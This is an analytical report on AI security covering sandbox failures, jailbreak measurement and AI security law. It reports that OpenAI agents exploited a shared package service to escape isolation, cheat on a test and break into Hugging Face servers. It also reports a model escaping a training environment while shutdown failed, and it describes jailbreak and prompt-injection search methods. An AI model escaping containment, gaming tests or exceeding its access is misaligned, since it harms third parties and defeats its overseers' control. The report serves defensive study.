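Isolation means running untrusted code where it cannot reach anything important. It failed at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well the company's models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to reach the open internet, but they could use a shared internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

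The agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to get online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Their search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into its systems, ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

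OpenAI's technical report describes several missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet on July 8. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in.

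The monitoring therefore worked better than the response. Component lists and timely updates could not have stopped the agents from exploiting flaws that nobody knew about, but other ordinary measures would have made their task harder. Many of the tests shared one set of credentials for the package service, which violated the principle of least privilege. The service also connected a supposedly isolated environment to the outside world, so the agents could get out through a flaw in one program.

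OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but the company expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's own investigation, although the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. Two outside research groups also published their own reports on the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

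RAND designed its security levels with human thieves in mind. The attacker in this case was an AI agent that was already inside, worked very fast, and was using a computer its owner had given it. Many of the same controls still apply, since a network with no outbound connections stops an agent from getting out as well as it stops a stolen file. But vetting staff and locking doors have no effect on software that is already running.

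### Rebuilding the walls

OpenAI removed the package service from these research environments, added separate layers of network controls and restricted access to the weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does, and the company says the new controls have also delayed its research.

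The controls failed again within weeks. On September 20, a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than in July, but a different control failed. OpenAI paused training again and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training of this kind.

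In October OpenAI moved training and testing to environments with no connection to the live internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. These results suggest that isolation needs continuous testing, because a barrier that holds against one model may not hold against the next.

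OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on these measures in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, says that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are the company's own claims, but an outside inspector could test them by trying to open a connection, ordering a halt and timing it.

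Many of the other protections can be tested in a similar way. In the table, "auditable" means that an outsider with access could check whether the tool is in place and working. That check would not show whether the tool would stop every attacker.

| Tool | What it protects | What it stops | Remaining gap | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and hashes | Data | Changes after collection | Content that was malicious from the start | Ordinary and auditable, but records are often incomplete |
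| Filtering | Data | Crude or obvious poison | Poison that looks like normal text | Ordinary, but its effect on poison is hard to audit |
| Differential privacy | Data | Learning much about one record | Repeated information, large values of ε | Available and auditable, but rare in large language models |
| Access control and fewer copies | Weights | Most casual thieves and many insiders | Trusted insiders, forgotten copies, capable states | Ordinary and auditable |
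| Limits on outgoing data | Weights | Fast copying of the whole file | Slow theft hidden in normal traffic | Available and auditable |
| Rate limits and account checks | Abilities of the model | Cheap copying through a few accounts | Thousands of coordinated accounts | In use, but outsiders see little of how well they work |
| Signatures | Model files and software | Tampering after signing | Stolen credentials, dishonest suppliers | Available and easy to audit |
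| Component lists | Infrastructure | Continued use of parts with known flaws | Unknown flaws | Ordinary and auditable |
| Confidential computing | Weights and data in use | Copying by administrators of the machine | Physical access, flaws in the chips | Sold commercially, partly auditable through attestation |
| Isolation | Infrastructure | Most attempts to reach other systems | Shared services, unknown flaws | Ordinary and auditable, but unproven against the strongest models |
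| Monitoring and shutdown | Infrastructure | Attacks that staff catch in time | Ignored alarms, switches that fail | In use, and drills can test it |

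## How can security that is not absolute be measured?

Testers can estimate how many attempts, or how much money, it takes to find a jailbreak for a chatbot, although nobody can certify that the chatbot will withstand the next one. The most detailed public example is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared four leading models in July 2026.

### A thousand random jailbreaks

FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million jailbreaks. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. FAR.AI tested whether these jailbreaks could get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

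To save money, FAR.AI first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. It repeated this with 24 other requests, then ran the remaining jailbreaks on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Cost per universal jailbreak found at random |
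|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to depend on details of the method, but the gap between Grok and Gemini depends on who is attacking. A random jailbreak was 3.5 times as likely to work on Grok as on Gemini, while a jailbreak from the expert was only 1.7 times as likely.

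### What counts as a success

An answer counted as harmful only if three automated graders agreed. When FAR.AI compared their verdicts with human judgments on 600 answers, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% on average and would not count as universal.

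FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but the graders' errors make this weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, the companies' filters blocked at least 80% of the biological requests that FAR.AI sent without a jailbreak, so much of the protection is probably real. Grading errors are also unlikely to explain the clean results for Claude and GPT, because people checked 200 answers from earlier models by the same two companies and found no successful jailbreaks.

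The graders did not check whether a harmful answer was correct, so a count of jailbreaks does not show how much they would help an attacker. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate each jailbreak by the abilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. The proposal is based on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Anthropic already reports severity in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which states that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, a weaker claim than finding no jailbreaks.

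The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often chatbots refuse harmless requests. All its test requests are harmful, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin. A security score is therefore hard to interpret without the same system's refusal rate on harmless requests.

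### The price of the first success

The figures of $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding the first. It imagined an attacker who takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests, and fully tests only those that work on at least half. A full test takes 103 requests, enough to be reasonably confident that a candidate is universal. The formula is roughly

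cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplication factor.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and 5% of candidates pass the quick test. The attacker then needs 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate on average. If one candidate in 50 is universal and there is no duplication, the first success costs about $64. Fully testing every candidate would raise that to $515.

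By this method, Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581, excluding biology. Without the quick test, the cost of breaking Grok in the chemical domain rises from $102 to $719.

The duplication factor raises the estimate when successful jailbreaks share techniques. If ten jailbreaks work equally well, and any two share half of their combined techniques, the formula treats them as 1.8 distinct jailbreaks and multiplies the estimate by 5.5. This increase is hard to justify for an attacker who searches at random. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker needs about 91 tries on average to find the first, however similar the ten are. The factor is more useful to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten with one repair.

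The estimates cover only the price of queries and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI therefore recommends using the estimates to compare models, not as absolute prices. When it varied its assumptions, the dollar figures changed but the ranking of the models did not.

### What it means to find nothing

If each random jailbreak has a probability p of working, the chance that 1,000 in a row fail is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p = 0.3%. A test with no successes in 1,000 tries therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any success rate above about 0.3%. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

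An attacker who made 1,000 more random tries at a success rate of 0.3% would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That rate is the worst case the test does not rule out, and the true rate may be zero. But if every rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely before the test, then even after 1,000 failures there would be about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 tries.

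The limit is also less reassuring when there are many possible attacks. If 0.3% of FAR.AI's 100 million combinations worked, 300,000 of them would be universal jailbreaks. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need to see about three million attacks fail in a row.

The limit applies only to jailbreaks sampled in the same way. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's, so a low rate for random attacks is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. The expert's 500 failures on each of the stronger models are separate evidence, and they put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the expert's success rate for each model.

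FAR.AI used the rule of three to estimate what it would cost to jailbreak the models it could not break. It calculated the cost as if about three candidates had worked, which gave $14,200, and described this as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. The figure is a lower limit on the average cost, so some attackers could spend less. At a success rate of 0.3%, about one attacker in seven would find a universal jailbreak within the first 50 candidates.

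The figure also depends on how hard the testers tried. If FAR.AI had tested 2,000 random candidates without success, the minimum would have doubled, even though the models were the same.

FAR.AI's $14,200 estimate may also be too high. Almost no candidate passes the quick test against a strong model, so an attacker who uses the quick test should need about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103. But FAR.AI gives the same estimate with and without the quick test. If that estimate is correct for an attacker who fully tests every candidate, the formula gives only about $1,100 for one who starts with the quick test. That is still more than the cost of breaking either weaker model, but the gap is much smaller.

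### Trying again

Many published results give the success rate of a single attempt, but real attackers can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows why this formula can mislead. All three imaginary agents fail 10% of the time on the first attempt.

| How the weakness is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
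|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 10% chance of failing | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Half the tasks have a 20% chance, the rest none | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| One task in ten always fails, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

VentureBeat's reported computer-use results for Claude Opus 4.6 look most like the second row, since attacks still failed in more than a fifth of cases after 200 attempts. Nobody could infer this from the single-attempt success rate, so a useful test gives the success rate after several different numbers of attempts.

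Attackers differ as much as tasks do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes contest figures for 4,508 people who made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of producing at least one success, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the others probably gave up early. Even so, those who succeeded did so 133 times on average, so the overall rate greatly understates what the best attackers can do.

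Repeating an attack is also a poor substitute for trying different ones. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of the automated permission check in Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic commissioned. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no prompt injection succeeded. If the 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%.

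The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this agent, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. This is consistent with the earlier result, because neither limit covers kinds of attack the testers did not try.

### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. It acknowledged that these can be particularly effective against the strongest models, but running them for every combination and request would have cost too much. Some of its jailbreaks continue the conversation after the model's first answer, but the follow-up messages don't depend on its answers.

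This exclusion matters most for the models that passed. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, attacked three of Anthropic's models, including Fable 5. Fixed methods, such as encodings and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, usually succeeding after one or two revisions. These results show that a model can be very resistant to fixed attacks but much less resistant to adaptive ones. They do not refute FAR.AI's result, because the attacks covered many kinds of harm and did not have to be universal.

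The minimum of $14,200 therefore applies only to FAR.AI's own search method. An attacker with a better method might spend less, and AISI's automated attack has already produced universal jailbreaks against strong classifiers.

Long conversations need separate tests too, because a user can spread a harmful request over many messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, changes that a single overall score would have hidden.

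### Robustness as a curve

Counting an attacker's attempts ignores that some take more computing than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures effort in arithmetic operations, so different kinds of attack can be compared whatever hardware they run on. For each attack, it plots the share of harmful requests on which the attack had succeeded against the average computing used so far. The curve shows what an attacker can achieve with any amount of computing up to the largest amount tested.

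The team tried three attacks on small open models, with up to ten steps for each of 200 requests. One attack used ready-made templates, one had a second model rewrite the prompt, and one used gradients. A gradient step tests 128 changes to the prompt, so it needs far more computation than sending one template. On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, the gradient attack needed about 400 trillion operations per request to succeed on half the requests, while the templates needed 23 trillion. After ten steps, the templates had succeeded on 94% of requests and the gradient attack on 73%.

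Measuring how much computing an attack needs can also change how a defense is judged. The team compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. The training raised the computing needed to reach 50% success from 21 to 25 trillion operations for templates and from 31 to 45 trillion for rewriting. But the gradient attack, which never reached 50% against the original model, did so against the safety-trained version with 189 trillion operations. A developer who had tested only templates or rewriting would have reported that the training improved security.

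Measuring security by the computing an attack needs makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing against the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights as against the one with half a billion. Most of this difference is because the larger model has 14 times as many weights, so each step takes more computing, while the number of steps rose only slightly.

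A count of operations leaves out the token fees an attacker pays to use a commercial service, and the new accounts the attacker may need when the company bans the old ones. It also leaves out skilled labour, which AISI measures in expert hours. Whatever the unit, a successful attack in a test gives only an upper limit on the resources needed to break a model, because someone may later find an attack that needs fewer.

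### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often report how many attacks they collected before training a model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that this number can be almost meaningless. The study compared two programs that learn to write prompt injections. Against a small Qwen3 model, one broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other broke 33% and produced 4,282.

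The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested each copy with three kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Against the most successful attack, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on the smaller one.

The likely reason is that both programs repeat themselves. They earn rewards for attacks that work, so once they find an effective trick they keep using it. They also earn rewards for variety, but these measure differences in wording, which a program can create by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

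To analyse the attacks' methods rather than their wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked and reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies a program had found so far explained a separate set of attacks. This score should keep rising as long as a program keeps discovering relevant strategies. It levelled off at about 0.2 for the program with the smaller collection and stopped improving early in training for the other. A new program that earned extra rewards for unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.6.

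The evidence that a larger collection produces a weaker defence is thin. In the main comparison, the defence failed on 19 of 40 tasks with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller one. The other three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks, and one favoured the larger collection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The failure rates therefore do not describe ordinary use.

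The finding about repetition is more convincing, although it relies on language models to identify and rate the strategies. A company that advertises resistance to 7,000 attacks may have tested only a few strategies, worded in 7,000 ways. The number of distinct strategies would be more informative than the number of attacks, if testers could agree on how to count them.

### Why results expire

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access because of a jailbreak for hacking, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the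 week of July 13, so its result applies to the model with the new classifier, not to the version released in June.

By September 1 Anthropic had replaced those safeguards again, in Fable 5.1. The new version blocked fewer harmless requests and let all users search source code for security flaws. A result for Fable 5 does not automatically apply to Fable 5.1, even if the new safeguards are just as good.

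New versions can also improve in one domain and not in others. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. FAR.AI tested the two versions only two weeks apart.

Results can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers find new methods and computing gets cheaper. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, but no later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released newer models. Gray Swan's more current tracker gave GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, a 2.9% chance of failing on a single attempt at biological misuse, compared with 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures come from different attacks from FAR.AI's and count single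 attempts, so they cannot fill the gaps in FAR.AI's table.

### Training for the test

Once a test becomes important, developers have a reason to prepare for it. FAR.AI encourages this, since its method can generate many jailbreaks that developers can use to improve their safeguards. This preparation does some good, because people use these techniques in practice. But a developer could train a filter on all 67 techniques and get a perfect score while remaining just as vulnerable to a technique outside the test.

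FAR.AI has withheld the details of the successful jailbreaks from the public but shared them with the companies so they could fix the problems. The more thoroughly the companies fix them, the less a repeat of the same test will reveal about other attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the set of attacks over time, which will help but will also make scores from different editions harder to compare.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. It has also run 19 public contests since September 2024, in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. The contests give it a steady supply of new attacks. But outsiders can't check the private items for duplicates, grading errors or requests that are actually harmless, so they have to trust the tester.

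Using both kinds of test can reveal whether a developer has prepared too narrowly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, improved far more against OpenAI's own automated attacker than against Gray Swan's attacks. Ordinary training against a familiar attacker would also produce such a gap, so the gap does not prove that anyone meant to game the test.

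## What do laws and standards demand today?

Legislators have had to write security rules for systems that nobody can fully secure. Outcome rules require a result, such as a model that resists attack, while process rules require stated steps, such as testing the model or publishing a security plan. Some rules also name a tool, such as a hash of the model file. Most recent laws on advanced AI are process rules, which a developer can follow even if somebody later breaks its model. A government seems to have come closest to demanding an unbreakable model in June 2026, when the United States restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak.

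### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses attacks on machine learning in unusual detail. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices and AI that filters job applications or assesses creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 also requires the systems to be "resilient" when outsiders without permission try to use a weakness to change what a system is used for, what it produces or how well it works. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

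*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidents and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate attacks. What researchers call adversarial robustness therefore falls under cybersecurity. The Act is stricter about accidents, requiring a system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over what attackers do.

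The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, so Article 15 applies to the recruiter's language model that scores CVs. It clearly covers an attack by a candidate who hides instructions in a CV, because the candidate is an outsider trying to alter the system's output. It fits jailbreaks less well, because the person who writes one is usually a customer whom the provider allows to send prompts. Nolte and colleagues would still count jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 does not apply to them.

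No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Is the bar impossible?

The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* argues that the Act has set an "impossibly high bar". It reads "resilient" literally and cites the long record of broken defences, supported by what it calls emerging mathematical theory. If "resilient" means that no attack ever succeeds, the evidence from image classifiers and chatbots supports this argument. The theorems support it less well, because they depend on conditions that many real systems may not meet.

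Nolte and colleagues read the EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty as relative. Article 15 requires only an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken its measures, as long as that risk is acceptable. On this reading, the Act allows for the fact that nobody can foresee every attack and that attackers adapt to defences.

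The legal reading is more convincing. The sentence requiring resilience has no qualifier of its own, but a court would read it alongside the surrounding sentences and articles, and few judges would choose an interpretation that bans every useful system in the category.

However, a relative duty is hard to follow if nobody has set the required level. Suppose a provider uses an image classifier that gets 60% of attacked pictures right. The best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard gets about 74%, and an ordinary undefended model gets none. The provider is behind if "state of the art" means the best published result, but may be well ahead if it means what most companies do. The Edinburgh argument is therefore wrong about impossibility but right that "resilient" gives engineers little guidance.

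### What the missing standards have to settle

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. A system that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by April 30, 2025. The standards bodies missed that date, and the cybersecurity standard is still in preparation.

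The standard will have to specify how to measure robustness, because the Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider. For example, suppose a system checks 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a tumour. Without an attack it makes ten mistakes, all false alarms, so its accuracy is 99%. If an attacker then makes it miss 25 tumours, its accuracy is still 96.5%, even though it now misses half the tumours. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under some metrics than others, and a provider who can choose the metric will be tempted to pick one that makes its model look better.

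The standard will also have to set how much accuracy a provider may give up for robustness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both, and Bunzel found that defended classifiers usually do worse on ordinary pictures. A defence that makes a medical system miss more tumours in everyday use could help it meet the robustness requirement while making the accuracy requirement harder to meet.

Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most research tests models alone. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component and then combine the results. Standards for this need careful drafting, because one based on the model alone would give a low rating to a sound design, such as an agent whose model is easy to fool but whose other software stops it from doing any damage.

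The Act also requires a system to perform "consistently" throughout its lifecycle, but does not define the word. For accuracy, Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance over time. The word is harder to apply to security, because a system that never changes becomes less secure as attackers find new methods, so a provider has to keep working on the system to keep its security consistent.

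### Duties for the largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model by attacking it, document the tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them.

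Most of Article 55 sets out steps that providers must take. A provider that finds a jailbreak during testing has met the duty to test, and must then address the problem. Only the cybersecurity duty requires a particular result, and its standard, "adequate", is no more precise than "appropriate".

The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the duties more concrete. Companies may sign it or show another way that they meet the duties. Signatories must write down a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, a minimum close to level SL3 on RAND's scale. The code does not require protection against the most capable states. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

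For jailbreaks, the code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". They need not be unbreakable, but the code does not specify how many hours, dollars or attempts they must withstand. The company proposes what is sufficient, and the Commission can disagree.

### Is a published jailbreak a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has stricter wording. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers may sell only products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and any cloud service from the same maker that the product needs to work. The requirement is demanding but achievable for ordinary software, because a manufacturer can look up the published flaws in its components and install the fixes.

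The Act would probably cover a chatbot's phone app and the model behind it, but probably not a service that people use only through a website. It is harder to say what counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines it as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to users and "other persons" as well as to computer systems.

Prompt injection easily meets this definition. In 2025 Microsoft gave an official vulnerability number to EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data without anyone clicking anything. The Act's preamble also mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks as risks that makers of high-risk AI should assess.

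It is less clear whether a jailbreak meets the definition. If a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the product's own security is intact and no data has leaked. Read literally, the definition might still cover this case because the poison could harm other people, but that would stretch a law about the security of digital products. The definition more plausibly covers a jailbreak that makes an agent break into another computer. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on this.

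A weakness is "exploitable" if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions. If jailbreaks count at all, one that anyone can copy from the internet qualifies. An attack that needs full access to a model's secret weights probably does not.

Whether a manufacturer can comply then depends on how one describes the weakness. If it is a particular prompt, the manufacturer can block that prompt. If it is the general technique, a classifier may block it in 99% of cases, as Anthropic's did after the order against Fable 5, but an attacker who keeps trying may still get through. If it is that language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, no assistant that reads email could lawfully go on sale, because this weakness has been widely known for years and nobody can remove it.

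The Act does not have to be read this way, because manufacturers apply the rule only "where applicable", based on a risk assessment. The sensible reading is that a manufacturer must deal with specific published attacks and limit the damage from the rest. The Commission would do better to state this before December 2027 than to leave each manufacturer to guess.

One duty has applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours. It would have to report an attack like EchoLeak if criminals used it. It would not have to report someone jailbreaking their own downloaded copy of a model, because exploitation counts as active only if the attacker lacks the system owner's permission, and here the attacker owns the system.

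### A British code and a European standard

The British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The code says developers and operators should work out who might attack the system, protect its data and infrastructure, test it before release, monitor it in use, and dispose of models and data safely. Some provisions name specific tools. For example, developers who share parts of a model must publish hashes so that others can check that the parts are authentic.

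The code's many "shall" statements have no legal force, but a company must meet them to claim that it follows the code. Nearly all of them describe steps to take. For example, a developer must have tested its system as part of a security assessment, but the code sets no score the system must reach. Any competent company could therefore comply, even if an expert can jailbreak its chatbot in ten minutes.

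ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers can cite the standard in contracts. But it does not carry the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so providers that follow it cannot assume they have met Article 15.

### Pass marks in China

China's standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and includes numerical requirements. It is formally a recommendation, but providers of many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and the standard sets out what that assessment should cover.

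| What the provider tests | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row is unusual and useful. Unlike FAR.AI's leaderboard, the standard penalises a chatbot that refuses everything.

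The samples are also large enough to separate good models from slightly worse ones. A model that answers 92% of all possible questions acceptably has about a 99% chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 random questions, while a model that answers 88% acceptably has about a 3% chance.

Many systems have met these outcome rules, but the required outcome has little to do with attackers. "Security" here mostly means controlling content. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial offences and violations of personal rights. The test questions come from a fixed bank, which the provider builds and updates. Testers don't reword refused questions to find a version that works. A model could therefore refuse 95% of the forbidden questions as written, yet answer all of them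 once a user added a universal jailbreak.

### Promises under American state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. They must follow that framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

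The law sets no minimum level of security. A developer that promised to stop only amateur thieves, and did so, would comply with this part of the law. But the promise would be public, so customers, journalists and competitors could compare it with other companies' promises. A company that advertised strong protection and neglected it would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers have no duty under this heading to report a theft that has not physically hurt anyone. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, asks signatories to report a serious security breach of this kind within five days.

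New York came close to adopting an outcome rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

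Illinois has gone further in requiring evidence. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company requires two people to approve each copy of the weights, as its framework may promise. A promise that safeguards are "robust" is much harder to audit, so the value of the audits will depend on how specific the frameworks are.

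Companies can comply with all three laws. None treats the discovery of a jailbreak as a violation in itself.

### Controls for American agencies

NIST's guidance on AI, including its taxonomy of attacks, is voluntary for companies. It carries more force when NIST incorporates it into SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must use. The catalogue has more than 1,000 measures, from access rules to incident response. An overlay is a set of these measures chosen and adapted for a particular situation.

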